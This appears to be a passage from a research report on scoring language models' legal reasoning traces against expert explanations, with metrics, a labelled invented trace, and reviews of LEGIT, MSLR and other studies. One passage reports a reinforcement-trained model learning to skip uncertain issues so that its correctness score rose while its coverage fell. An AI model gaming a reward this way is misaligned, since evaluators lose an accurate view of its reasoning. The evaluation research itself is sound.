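> 4. Write "FINAL LABEL: fair" or "FINAL LABEL: unfair", and explain the reasoning behind your decision.
> 5. State your confidence in the decision from 0 to 100%, and explain it.

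The explicit provisional label is an addition to Wang and Zhao's prompts. In one of their examples, the task is to decide whether two questions about beautiful beaches mean the same thing. At stage two, the model writes only that one question is about several beaches and the other about one. At stage five, it refers to a "change of judgment", although it had given no earlier judgement. Recording a provisional label lets a researcher see whether the model revised its answer.

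An invented trace shows what the five stages might produce:

> 1. The clause sends every dispute to an arbitrator in San Francisco, whose decision is binding.
> 2. It seems to favour the platform. PROVISIONAL LABEL: unfair.
> 3. Arbitration can be fair, but here it is compulsory and far from the consumer's home, so the first judgement stands.
> 4. FINAL LABEL: unfair. The consumer cannot go to court, would have to travel abroad, and has no assurance that the arbitrator will apply the law.
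> 5. Confidence: 92%. The contract might contain an exception for European consumers.

The model states a label within 24 words and then writes another 57, which contain nearly all the legal reasons. It states those reasons most fully after the final label.

### What the order rules out

A language model generates text from left to right, so each part can depend only on the parts before it. Let $x$ be the prompt with the clause, $y$ the label and $e$ the explanation. If the label comes first, the probability of the whole output is

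$$p(y, e \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\, p(e \mid x, y).$$

The explanation does not appear in the first factor, so it has no influence on the label. If the reasoning comes first, the probability is

$$p(e, y \mid x) = p(e \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, e),$$

and the label may depend on the reasoning. It need not, since the model could ignore $e$ and answer from the clause alone.

In a metacognitive trace, let $u$ be the interpretation, $y_2$ the provisional label, $c$ the criticism and $y_4$ the final label. Leaving out the confidence statement, the probability is

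$$p(u \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, u)\; p(c \mid x, u, y_2)\; p(y_4 \mid x, u, y_2, c)\; p(e \mid x, u, y_2, c, y_4).$$

The criticism can therefore change the final label, but the explanation at stage four cannot, because it comes after the label. This complicates a study of both agreement and faithfulness. Researchers comparing the trace with a lawyer's explanation will naturally use stage four, where the reasons are most complete, but the text that could have affected the final label is in stages one to three. They should score the stages separately. They could also put the explanation before the label in stage four, though the provisional label would still precede it.

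An explanation written after its label can't have produced that label, but it may still be accurate. The model might have relied on the San Francisco location and then reported that correctly.

In Wang and Zhao's original templates, the model also repeats its answer in a set sentence at the end, after the explanation. But it has already stated its decision at stage four, so giving a different final answer would contradict it.

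Experiments that compare accuracy under different orders of answer and reasoning are less informative than they look. Nguyen and Nguyen (2024), in *Employing Label Models on ChatGPT Answers Improves Legal Text Entailment Performance*, asked an early version of ChatGPT whether statements followed from given articles of law. Out of 109 questions, it got 73 right (66.97%) when it gave only an answer, 74 (67.89%) when it answered and then explained, and 77 (70.64%) when it reasoned first, a difference of at most four questions.

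Prompts called "chain-of-thought" do not always put the reasoning first. In *LAMUS*, Wang, Pobbathi and Chen (2026) had models sort sentences from American court opinions into categories such as fact, issue and analysis. LLaMA-3-8B was 65.4% accurate with a plain request for labels and 75.9% accurate with their chain-of-thought prompt. They describe the model as reasoning before it chose a label, but in the prompt they print, the label comes first, followed by a justification and a confidence score. If they used that prompt, the written reasons cannot explain the gain, which may have come from the stricter output format.

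### Wang and Zhao's accuracy results

Wang and Zhao tested their prompt on four models (Llama 2, PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and ten datasets, using 600 randomly chosen examples from each dataset. Three of the datasets are legal. In EUR-LEX the model assigns topics to EU laws, and in LEDGAR it sorts contract provisions by type. UNFAIR-ToS, which comes from the CLAUDETTE contracts, covers eight kinds of unfair term.

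For tasks with several labels, researchers usually report two versions of F1. For each label $\ell$, they count the correct assignments $TP_\ell$, the false alarms $FP_\ell$ and the misses $FN_\ell$. Micro-F1 pools the counts, and macro-F1 averages the separate scores of the $L$ labels:

$$\text{micro-F1} = \frac{2\sum_\ell TP_\ell}{2\sum_\ell TP_\ell + \sum_\ell FP_\ell + \sum_\ell FN_\ell}, \qquad \text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_\ell \frac{2\,TP_\ell}{2\,TP_\ell + FP_\ell + FN_\ell}$$

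Common labels dominate micro-F1, while macro-F1 gives a rare label such as unfair arbitration as much weight as any other. GPT-4's scores without examples in the prompt, out of 100, were:

| Micro-F1 / macro-F1 | Chain-of-thought | Plan first, then solve | Metacognitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUR-LEX | 37.4 / 24.8 | 39.6 / 27.1 | 43.8 / 29.9 |
| LEDGAR | 73.6 / 59.4 | 75.4 / 60.7 | 78.1 / 62.8 |
| UNFAIR-ToS | 54.7 / 38.5 | 58.3 / 41.7 | 64.0 / 45.3 |

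The metacognitive prompt did best on all three legal datasets, including with the other three models. On UNFAIR-ToS, worked examples helped even more than the metacognitive prompt did. With five examples and ordinary chain-of-thought, GPT-4 scored 69.2 / 50.3, which is better than its score with the metacognitive prompt and no examples. Combining the five examples with the metacognitive prompt raised its score to 75.6 / 55.8.

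Wang and Zhao's results call for caution because they reported the best of several attempts and had no label-only condition. Without that condition, the results do not show that any of the written reasoning beat a bare answer. The absolute scores are also hard to interpret. Their "8 + 1" classes for UNFAIR-ToS suggest that they counted "no unfair term" as a label. In the version of the CLAUDETTE data used in *Text to Trust* (Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues, 2025), about 89% of the clauses are fair. If Wang and Zhao's sample was similar, a program that called every clause fair would have had a micro-F1 near 90, far above GPT-4's 64.0.

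The larger gap for this report is that Wang and Zhao did not examine the model's reasons. They write that their method addresses the "why" behind a response as well as how the model responds, but they measured only the labels and the model's stated confidence, which was high for many wrong answers. They did not compare any reasoning trace with an expert's explanation or test whether the traces were faithful.

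They read the wrong answers and sorted them by type. Across all ten datasets, 68.3% were "overthinking" errors, in which the model complicated a simple question, and 31.7% were "overcorrection" errors, in which its self-criticism led it away from an accurate first reading. On the arbitration clause, an overcorrecting model might first answer "unfair", then reflect that arbitration is often cheaper than a lawsuit, and end with "fair". The two types are hard to tell apart. In the published example of each, the model correctly judges at stage two that a word has different meanings in two sentences, then wrongly reverses itself by stage four.

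For the legal datasets, Wang and Zhao used a different pair of categories, classing 52.2% of the errors as misreadings of complex legal language and 47.8% as departures from accepted legal reasoning or precedent. They give no legal examples, and it isn't obvious how a model departs from precedent when it assigns topics to a statute. A researcher who wants to classify mistakes in legal traces would do better to develop new categories with a lawyer.

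### Whether written reasoning still helps

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested metacognitive prompting on legal labels. The closest evidence concerns a simpler method. In *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o draft a label, review it and then revise it. Compared with answering directly, this lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 78.0% in identifying types of contract clause, but raised it from 44.4% to 45.5% in classifying the function of passages in court decisions. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered accuracy on both tasks, to 79.8% and 43.9%.

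*Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (Vaddi, 2026) compared chain-of-thought with direct answers for nine small or inexpensive models. Chain-of-thought raised average accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on ContractNLI, a dataset of non-disclosure agreements. It lowered accuracy by 16.0 points on CaseHOLD, where the model picks a case's holding from five options, and by 3.8 points on predicting which human rights articles a state had violated.

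Much of the gain on ContractNLI came from one weak model, Nemotron-9B, which often failed to give a readable label when it answered directly. In the one sample for which Vaddi reports each model's change, the models gained an average of 7.4 points, or 2.9 if Nemotron is excluded. GPT-4o-mini did not improve.

Some of the loss on CaseHOLD may also be an artefact of the scoring. Vaddi's software recorded only the first label in an output, so a model that considered option A before settling on option C would have been scored on A. Vaddi suggests that the models lost track of the answer format, which is also possible. Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 19.2 points on the same task, so written reasoning does not always lower scores.

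The results in *LAMUS* are just as mixed. The chain-of-thought prompt raised accuracy for two models and lowered it for three, and one model scored 5.41% with every prompt. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects* (2025) describes the benefit for legal reasoning as unclear and cites a meta-analysis by Sprague and colleagues that found large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic reasoning.

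Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that writing out reasons makes a model label clauses better. Most of these models are also much less capable than current ones, so researchers should run the label-only prompt on the same clauses and measure the difference.

Metacognitive prompting has changed little since 2024. *Think²* (2026) criticises it as static, because the model goes through the same five stages however hard the task is. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes evidence that reasoning models have started to criticise themselves and reflect in a similar way without being prompted.

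### The 2025 study of unfair clauses

In the most relevant recent test of language models on consumer contracts, Panarelli and colleagues compared seven language models with eight conventional classifiers on an enlarged CLAUDETTE collection of 142 contracts. The test produced no reasoning traces because they instructed the language models to leave out any explanation. Their best approach used two prompts for each category of unfair term. The model first decided whether the clause concerned the subject of that category and, if so, whether it was unfair.

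The best language model, Qwen-32B, reached a micro-F1 of 0.95 and a macro-F1 of 0.72. The best classifier, a small model trained on legal text and then on the contracts, scored 0.96 and 0.78. Qwen-32B was close on micro-F1 but clearly behind on macro-F1, which is the better guide here because only 3,049 of the collection's 37,895 sentences contain an unfair clause. A program that called every sentence fair would score about 0.92 on micro-F1 and 0.10 on macro-F1.

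Arbitration was its worst category, with an F1 of 0.48. The classifier with the best overall score reached 0.56 on these clauses, and another classifier reached 0.67. The smaller language models often flagged sentences that only described the arbitration procedure, such as one from the meditation app Headspace that named the law governing the arbitration and the association that would handle it. We would expect this mistake if the word "arbitration" were enough to trigger the label "unfair", but without traces we cannot know what reasons the models would have given.

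### Whether to include the annotation guidelines

Lawyers who label clauses normally work from written guidelines, so it seems fair to give the model the same ones. Panarelli and colleagues built their prompts from the CLAUDETTE guidelines because the category names alone might not give a model enough information.

The expert's three main reasons against the San Francisco clause are compulsory arbitration, a foreign location and the arbitrator's discretion, which are also the conditions in the guidelines for arbitration. A model with the guidelines in its prompt can match the expert's reasons by copying them, just as it could copy Glannon's reasons from his introductions. Its trace would then get a high agreement score for reasons that the researcher supplied.

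For six of the nine categories, such as unilateral termination, the guidelines describe all clauses as potentially unfair without explaining why. A trace that reads "the guidelines treat all such clauses as unfair" might be completely faithful, but a consumer would not learn from it why the clause might be unfair. Panarelli and colleagues left these blanket statements out of their second prompt to avoid biasing the model.

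The safest approach is to run the model on every clause twice, once with only the general test from Article 3 of the directive and once with the full guidelines. The first run shows which reasons the model can supply itself, and the second shows how well it applies criteria written by someone else. If the agreement score rises sharply in the second run but the labels stay the same, the model is probably copying its reasons from the guidelines.

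Worked examples create the same problem if they include an expert's reasons, and automatic prompt improvement can create it too. In *Efficient Prompt Optimisation for Legal Text Classification with Proxy Prompt Evaluator* (2025), a language model receives clauses it misclassified using a prompt, along with the correct labels, and suggests a better prompt. The new prompt may include the experts' criteria. A researcher who uses this method should improve the prompt on one set of clauses, then collect the traces on another set without changing the prompt further.

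### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a long trace before its visible answer whichever prompt it receives, so asking it for only a label does not provide a baseline without reasoning. Juttu and colleagues told several models, including OpenAI's reasoning models, which reason out of sight before answering, to classify contract clauses without explanations. The reasoning model o3-mini had an F1 of 58.2, but o1-mini, also a reasoning model, scored 44.2, about the same as GPT-4o's 44.1. All of them found about nine in ten of the unfair clauses and raised many false alarms. About seven in ten of the clauses GPT-4o flagged were fair.

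In its hidden trace, a reasoning model may also have considered the clause at length, criticised its own view and settled on an answer before writing its "preliminary judgement". The five visible stages would then be a report of that earlier reasoning, arranged in the order the prompt requires. An apparent change of label between stages two and four would be weak evidence that the criticism changed the model's answer.

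Some providers withhold the full reasoning trace or show only a summary. A summary may omit false starts and tentative labels, which help show when the model reached its answer, so results based on a summary apply only to the summary. For a study of faithfulness, an openly downloadable model is better because the researcher can save everything it writes. The researcher should then score agreement separately for the full trace and the visible answer.

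### Repeated runs and records

Most models choose each token partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. Nguyen and Nguyen ran the same prompt ten times at each of ten temperatures. At 0.3, accuracy ranged from 62.39% to 75.23% and averaged 69.45%. Even at 0.1, the best and worst runs were 4.59 points apart, which is more than the difference between their three types of prompt. Reporting only the best run at 0.3 would have overstated accuracy by nearly six points.

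Wang and Zhao set the temperature to zero for most of their tests. The model always picks the most probable token at this setting, so repeated runs should be almost identical. Their choice of the best result may therefore have made less difference, unless they also changed the prompts between attempts. But a temperature of zero also yields only one trace for each clause, which hides other reasons the model might have given.

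Researchers often combine several runs by taking the most common label. Tseng and colleagues did this with five chain-of-thought runs and recovered the small losses that a single run had caused. But a majority label has no single reasoning trace behind it. If seven of ten runs end in "unfair", they may give seven different explanations, and choosing the one closest to the lawyer's would inflate the agreement score. It is better to score each trace against its own label and report the average and spread.

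For each run, the researcher should keep:

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The exact prompt, with any guidelines and examples | To find reasons that the model could have copied |
| The model version, date, temperature and length limit | To repeat the run |
| The complete output, including failed runs | To prevent selection of the best traces |
| Every label in the output and its position | To separate text before a label from text after it |
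| Any missing label or cut-off answer | To tell formatting failures from legal mistakes |
| Whether the trace is complete, summarised or hidden | To know what the agreement score describes |

The label-extraction software should read only the line that begins "FINAL LABEL". A program that took the first label it found, as Vaddi's did, would record the provisional judgement from every metacognitive trace and miss any later change.

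## Scoring how far the trace agrees with the expert

The researcher can compare a trace with the lawyer's explanation by dividing both into separate reasons, deciding which ones match, and counting the matches. This takes longer than rating the overall resemblance from 1 to 10, but it is more informative, because two raters could both choose 6 and have quite different faults in mind.

### Splitting and matching reasons

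A *reason unit* is one separable reason in a trace or an expert explanation. It normally contains a fact, a legal rule or standard that makes the fact matter, and a direction (the label it supports). "The arbitration takes place abroad, which makes it harder for the consumer to bring a claim" is one unit supporting "unfair". "This clause concerns arbitration" is not a unit, because it supports neither label. Statements of the label or of the model's confidence don't count either.

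Whoever splits one text into units should not have seen the other, since a person who has seen the lawyer's list will tend to cut the trace to fit it. Repeated reasons count as one unit. This matters most for metacognitive traces, where the model often states the same reason in its criticism and again in its final explanation. If the model withdraws a reason while criticising itself, the splitter should mark it as withdrawn and leave it out of the score for the final answer.

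Two units match if they have the same fact, the same rule and the same direction. "San Francisco is a neutral place with experienced arbitrators" doesn't match the lawyer's objection to a foreign location, because it uses the same fact to support the opposite conclusion. Experts often leave the rule unstated, as in the CLAUDETTE rationales. The matcher's instructions could then be to assume the rule a lawyer would take for granted and to reject a trace unit that relies on a different one.

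The matcher should not know which label the model or the expert chose. Someone who knows that both answered "unfair" may accept a vague resemblance as a match. The researcher can delete every label from the texts, including provisional ones, and present the units in random order. Each reason still hints strongly at the label it supports, so these steps reduce the bias without removing it.

Let $T$ be the number of units in the trace and $E$ the number in the expert explanation. $M_T$ is the number of trace units that match something in the expert's list, and $M_E$ is the number of expert units that match something in the trace. Precision, recall and F1 are then

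$$P = \frac{M_T}{T}, \qquad R = \frac{M_E}{E}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

$M_T$ and $M_E$ are usually equal, but they differ when one broad reason covers several narrow ones, as in the two lawyers' lists for the Badoo clause.

A model could score well on recall alone by listing every objection it could think of. This is a real risk because in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, GPT-5.4 referred to about 21 paragraphs of the facts per case, while the court referred to about 13.

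### Scoring the San Francisco clause

The lawyer had three reasons against the arbitration clause: it is binding, it sends the consumer abroad, and it lets the arbitrator decide by discretion instead of law. (The significant imbalance is the standard behind all three, so it isn't a separate unit here.) Suppose that the model writes this trace:

> The consumer must accept arbitration and cannot go to court. The arbitration takes place in San Francisco, outside the consumer's country. The arbitrator's discretion would let the platform change the contract whenever it likes. Travelling to California would cost more than most consumer claims are worth. Label: unfair.

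| Reason in the trace | Closest reason from the expert | Match |
|---|---|---|
| The consumer cannot go to court | Arbitration is binding | Yes |
| The arbitration is in San Francisco | Arbitration takes place abroad | Yes |
| Discretion lets the platform change the contract | The arbitrator decides by discretion instead of law | No: same fact, wrong rule |
| Travel would cost more than the claim | None | No |

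Two of the trace's four reasons match, and they cover two of the expert's three:

$$P = \frac{2}{4} = 0.50, \qquad R = \frac{2}{3} \approx 0.67, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \frac{2}{4} \times \frac{2}{3}}{\frac{2}{4} + \frac{2}{3}} \approx 0.57$$

The two unmatched reasons lower precision equally, although only one is wrong. The reason about changing the contract is a legal mistake, because an arbitrator's power to decide a dispute does not let the platform rewrite the terms. The reason about travel costs is valid, and the expert probably left it out because it seemed obvious. A lawyer should therefore sort the unmatched reasons into valid, mistaken and irrelevant ones, and the researcher should report the number of each alongside F1.

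If the expert had listed travel costs among the premises taken for granted, the scorer could drop that unit from the count. Precision would rise to 2/3 and F1 to 0.67. If a lenient matcher instead accepted the third reason because it mentions the arbitrator's discretion, precision would be 3/4, recall 1 and F1 0.86. With so few units, a single decision can move F1 from 0.57 to 0.86, so scorers have to write down the rules before they start matching, and the score for one clause means little without scores for many others.

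F1 also treats all reasons as equally important. Suppose the trace had listed the compulsory arbitration and the foreign location as minor drawbacks, and had given the platform's power to change the contract as the decisive reason the clause was unfair. The label would still be right and F1 would still be 0.57, but the argument for the label would depend on a legal mistake. To catch this, the matcher can mark the reason presented as decisive in each text and record whether the two match.

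### Why similar wording is not agreement

Matching by hand is slow, so it is tempting to let software compare the two texts. The simplest measures count shared words. Consider these two sentences:

> The consumer is free to sue in a local court.
>
> The consumer is not free to sue in a local court.

The two sentences share 10 of their 11 distinct words, an overlap of 0.91, but one supports calling a clause fair and the other supports calling it unfair. "Users must give up their right to a hearing before judges at home" makes much the same point as the second sentence but shares only "to" and "a" with it, an overlap of 0.09. Word-based measures can also miss changes in meaning caused by word order. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) gives the example of "The cat sat on a mat", which these measures typically rate as closer to "The mat sat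 on a cat" than to "My cat sat on a rug".

*Embeddings* were supposed to solve this problem. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with related meanings get similar vectors. Software then measures the angle between two vectors $a$ and $b$ with *cosine similarity*:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to individual words, comparing each word in one sentence with each word in the other. Across the outputs of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, its scores tracked human judgements better than older measures did. Paraphrases have similar embeddings, but adding "not" to a sentence often changes its embedding very little.

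*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models rated the negation as more similar to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth rated them equal. The models did better on a larger collection, where they rated the paraphrase above the negation about 77% of the time when people had judged the original and the paraphrase nearly equivalent. An error in nearly a quarter of cases would still be far too many for scoring legal reasons.

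The most direct evidence about legal language comes from Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, who made 373 small edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes. Replacing *doit* (must) with *peut* (may), for example, turns a duty into a choice. Baral then calculated how far each edit lowered a similarity measure $m$, as a share of the drop for an unrelated sentence:

$$\text{margin} = \frac{m(s, s) - m(s, s')}{m(s, s) - m(s, u)}$$

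Here $s$ is the original sentence, $s'$ is the edited sentence, which reverses the rule, and $u$ is an unrelated sentence from the same statutes. A margin near 0 means that the measure gave $s'$ almost the same score as $s$, and a margin of 1 means that it gave $s'$ the same score as $u$.

| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| Seven embedding and BERTScore measures | 0.02–0.04 |
| Shared words | 0.08 |
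| A language model asked to grade the match | 0.37 |
| An entailment model, run in both directions | 0.67 |

An entailment model estimates whether one sentence follows from another. Running it in both directions tests whether each follows from the other, which is closer to what matching requires. The two-way method's lead may be partly an artefact because, as Baral points out, entailment models train on many examples with negations and swapped quantifiers. Exchanging "insurer" and "insured" affected scores least of all the edits, with an average margin of 0.035 across 13 methods. This is a serious weakness in law, where it matters greatly which party owes the duty.

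Checking a similarity measure against human ratings may not expose the problem. In a separate collection of simplified insurance clauses, which five law students had rated for how well they preserved legal meaning, the difference in length between two texts had a correlation of 0.64 with the ratings, compared with 0.48 for the best embedding measure. Yet length had the lowest margin on the edited statutes, 0.01. The students had deducted a point for each error, and the most common error was omission, which also shortens the text.

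Embeddings contain some information about negation, but a check based on a similarity cut-off can still miss reversals of meaning. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examined a software check that treats two instructions as equivalent if their cosine similarity is at least 0.60. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left a similarity of 0.96, and the check missed all 56 changes of meaning in the test. But when Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared just as many words, the two strongest embedding models gave the paraphrase the higher similarity score in 79% to 90% of comparisons. A cut-off was hard to choose because the best one depended on how much wording the two texts shared.

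Embeddings can help find pairs of reason units that might match, but someone still has to check the fact, the rule and the direction of each pair.

### A baseline from other cases

Even with careful matching, a trace can get credit for a generic reason. "The clause favours the platform over the consumer" is true of almost every unfair clause, and a model could write it after reading only the first line. To measure how much of the agreement comes from such reasons, the researcher computes a *shuffled baseline* by scoring each trace against the expert explanations of other cases with the same label, using the same matching rules.

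If $t_i$ is the trace for case $i$, $e_j$ the expert explanation for case $j$, and $C_i$ the set of other cases with the same label, the baseline for that trace is

$$B_i = \frac{1}{|C_i|} \sum_{j \in C_i} F_1(t_i, e_j).$$

Suppose another clause requires binding arbitration in Singapore and makes the consumer pay all the fees. Its expert explanation cites binding arbitration, a foreign location and the fees. The trace for the San Francisco clause matches two of these three reasons if the matcher treats "outside the consumer's country" as the same fact in both cases. The trace's F1 against this explanation is 0.57, the same as against the explanation of its own clause. The trace doesn't distinguish the two clauses because it gets the arbitrator's discretion wrong.

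The label has to be the same because reasons for "fair" and "unfair" point in opposite directions, so comparing across labels would give a baseline close to zero and make any trace look good. Matching only the label shows whether a trace fits the topic better than a random unfair clause would. A stricter version also matches the category, so that arbitration clauses are compared only with other arbitration clauses. This shows whether the trace picks up the details of the particular clause.

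The matcher should receive the shuffled pairs mixed in with the real ones, with nothing to indicate which are which. The researcher can test whether the difference could be due to chance by randomly reassigning the explanations within each label thousands of times and counting how often the average F1 is at least as high as it is for the real pairs.

A small difference does not necessarily mean that the model has reasoned badly. Most unfair arbitration clauses in the CLAUDETTE collection have the same main rationale, so even a perfect trace would match many of the wrong explanations. The second lawyer's explanation, which sets the ceiling, helps here too. If $A$ is the average F1 of the traces with their own cases, $B$ the shuffled average and $H$ the second lawyer's average agreement with the first, then

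$$\frac{A - B}{H - B}$$

gives the trace's position between generic reasoning and a second expert. With $A = 0.55$, $B = 0.40$ and $H = 0.70$, the result is 0.5, or half the distance. If $H$ is barely above $B$, the cases are too alike for this test, and the researcher needs more varied ones. Baral's unrelated sentences play a similar part in the margin formula, since they show how low a score falls when the texts share only a legal style.

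### Issue trees from Korean judgments

Reasons can be matched on a much larger scale using court judgments, which already record the disputed issues and how the court resolved each one. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2026) builds the LEGIT dataset from about 24,000 Korean civil and administrative judgments and sets aside 300 of them for testing.

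They represent each judgment as a tree. The top level is what the claimant wants, such as payment under an accident insurance policy. The issues that decide the claim are below it, each with a party's argument and the court's conclusion. For example, the insurer has to pay if the death was an insured accident, which must be sudden, fortuitous and external. Whether it was external may depend on whether the person choked or had an existing illness.

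The model receives the facts and the claim, and has to predict the court's order and explain it. For each issue, a scorer records whether the trace raises it (*coverage*) and whether it reaches the court's conclusion (*correctness*). If there are $N$ issues below the top of the tree, and the trace covers $C$ of them and gets $K$ of those right, the score out of 10 is

$$5 \times [\text{correct order}] + 2 \times \frac{C}{N} + 3 \times \frac{K}{N}.$$

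Lee and colleagues had two groups of lawyers score the same traces for 44 cases. The lawyers were told to accept a legally equivalent argument when scoring coverage, but when scoring correctness, to require a sum of money or the starting date for interest to be exactly right. The groups' scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87. The two human rights specialists agreed far less when they highlighted case facts, but the tasks are hardly comparable, because checking a trace against a finished list is much easier than deciding which reasons belong on it.

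GPT-4.1 had the highest average of the 12 models, at 5.71. A model that gave the correct order and no reasons would receive 5 points, so the total is a poor measure of agreement with the court's reasoning. A study of agreement should therefore use coverage and correctness separately. Coverage is a form of recall, and the formula doesn't penalize irrelevant issues, so a researcher who adopts it should also count those.

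Reporting the two components separately helps to identify what went wrong. In the insurance case, EXAONE-3.5-7.8B never listed the three conditions for an insured accident, so it missed most of the dispute. OpenAI's o3 did examine the cause of death but concluded from a paramedic's report that the person had choked, and the court disagreed. The two traces could easily have the same F1 score despite these different errors.

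Lee and colleagues also tried two ways of improving a small model, Gemma-3-4B. The first was retrieval, in which the model receives statutes and precedents that a search program has found for the case. This raised the total score by about 0.4 points and improved all three components. The second was reinforcement learning, with the LEGIT score as the reward. The trained model got more orders and issues right but covered fewer issues. Lee and colleagues think it learned to avoid uncertain issues because a wrong conclusion on a small issue often leads to a wrong conclusion on the larger one above it. Correctness scores alone would have shown an improvement, even though the traces left out more of the court's reasons.

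The benefit of retrieval is harder to explain. One of the search programs found only about 4% of the authorities the courts had cited, yet scores rose by around 0.4 points for all three models that used it. Lee and colleagues suggest that seeing any relevant legal text may prompt a model to reason more like a lawyer. If so, better agreement doesn't show that the models applied the right law.

The reference has a weakness too. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote both the issue trees and the statements of facts, and it drew the facts from the entire judgment, including the court's analysis. The researchers corrected the 300 test cases by hand, but the model being tested still starts with preselected facts, as it does with the Strasbourg judgments.

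### IRAC recall in insider-trading cases

The MSLR dataset in *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects* uses a form instead of a tree. It covers 1,389 Chinese insider-trading decisions from 2005 to 2024. Legal experts, with help from a language model, recorded an average of 43 items from each decision, such as when the inside information arose, how the trader learned of it and which law applied. The experts arranged these items in IRAC order.

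The main measure is *IRAC recall*. For each of $N$ cases, let $R_i$ be the number of items in the expert's record and $O_i$ the number that the model's trace matches:

$$\text{IRAC recall} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{O_i}{R_i}$$

With the standard prompt, o1-mini scored highest of 19 models, at 72.49%. This may overstate its agreement with the experts' reasoning, because the scored items include the trader's name, gender and year of birth. These are not reasons, and a model may be able to copy them from the case description. As with LEGIT, extra reasons do not lower the score.

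The matching has the weakness that Frias found. Dates and amounts must match exactly, but the software accepts any pair of descriptions or legal provisions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6. The failed check used the same cut-off with a different embedding model. Two articles of the same securities law are likely to have very similar embeddings, so a trace could cite the wrong article and still get credit.

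One published example involves this kind of mistake. An official at a Shenzhen company bought 83,700 shares in December 2007, a week before the public learned of a deal that the official had helped to review. DeepSeek-R1 got the facts largely right under two different prompts. With the standard prompt, it also correctly applied the 2005 version of the securities law. But when the prompt prescribed a sequence of steps, it applied provisions from the 2019 version, which did not exist at the time of the trade.

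The researchers had designed that sequence with legal experts. It runs from the formation of the inside information through the trader's awareness, the trade and the illegal gains to the applicable law and the penalty. It had very different effects on different models:

| IRAC recall (%) | Standard prompt | Expert-designed steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.06 | 71.78 |
| o3-mini | 63.55 | 67.37 |
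| o1-mini | 72.49 | 70.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.81 | 58.61 |
| QwQ-32B | 65.74 | 55.54 |

Recall rose for 13 of the 19 models, including all four specialised for law, but fell for four of the seven reasoning models. A third version of the prompt told the model to plan its own steps and then follow them. The researchers report that this worked better than the expert-designed steps, but they show the comparison only in a chart. They believe an imposed structure interferes with how reasoning models already work. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones. Still, an IRAC template might lower agreement as well as raise it, which matters when comparing prompts.

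A language model also graded the traces for logical coherence. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.82 out of 100 with the standard prompt, while o1-mini, which had the highest recall, scored 69.69. The grader was also a DeepSeek model, which may have helped DeepSeek-R1. Still, the gap illustrates that a coherent trace can omit much of what the experts recorded.

### Supplying the expert's steps one at a time

These scores show how much of the expert's reasoning is missing from a trace, but one early mistake may cause all the later gaps. A model that starts with the wrong rule will probably apply it wrongly too. Calais, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonic Scaffolding as a Diagnostic Lens for Legal Reasoning in LLMs*, looked for the point of failure by giving models the expert's steps one by one.

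The researchers used 3,123 multiple-choice questions from the Brazilian bar exam, with explanations by law professors. A language model sorted each explanation into facts, issue, rule, application and conclusion. The 17 tested models, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, first answered without help, then with the expert's facts, then with the facts and the issue, and so on. Before revealing the text of the rule, the researchers gave only the name of the law, to see whether the model could recall its contents.

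| Correct answers (%) | Question only | Facts, issue and name of the law | Plus text of the rule | Plus application | Plus conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 95 | 96 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63 | 64 | 80 | 88 | 90 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 61 | 67 | 88 | 97 | 98 |
| Jurema-7B | 67 | 59 | 70 | 87 | 84 |

Adding the text of the rule produced the largest improvement for most models. Gemma-3-27B gained 21 points from it, after gaining only six from all the earlier additions. It could evidently interpret many of the questions but could not recall the law well enough, even when given its name. Jurema-7B, a small model specialised in Brazilian law, gained most from seeing the rule applied. The later columns are less informative because the expert's application of the rule often nearly reveals the answer.

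Calais and colleagues measure the help a model needs with *errors-to-success*, the number of the first stage $\ell$ at which its answer $y_\ell$ is correct:

$$E2S = \min\{\ell : y_\ell = 1\}$$

A model that is wrong at stages 0, 1 and 2 and right from stage 3 onward has a value of 3. A second measure, *success-to-errors*, is the number of stages between the first correct answer and the next wrong one, or 0 if there is no later mistake. Calais and colleagues treat lower values as more stable, so a model that fails one stage after its first success oddly scores better than one that fails three stages after.

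*Stable accuracy* is easier to interpret. It counts a question only if the model answers correctly at every stage, including without help. For some mid-sized models it was up to 30 points below ordinary accuracy, so many of their correct answers became wrong when correct information was added. Calais and colleagues also shuffled the results between questions within each stage. This left each stage's accuracy unchanged, but stable accuracy fell sharply. They take this as a sign of coherent reasoning. A simpler explanation is that some questions are easy at every stage and others are hard, which would produce the same drop.

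The study scored the chosen answers, not the text of the traces. It therefore locates the step at which a model needs help, which may not be where its written reasons depart from the expert's. Combining the study's method with reason units would cover both. For the San Francisco clause, the researcher could supply the facts first, then the test in Article 3, then the lawyer's application of that test to the foreign location. Each stage should count only the reasons not yet supplied, since the model could copy the others. If the claim that the platform can change the contract disappears once the model has the text of Article 3, the model probably got the rule wrong; if the claim remains, the model more likely misread the word "discretion".

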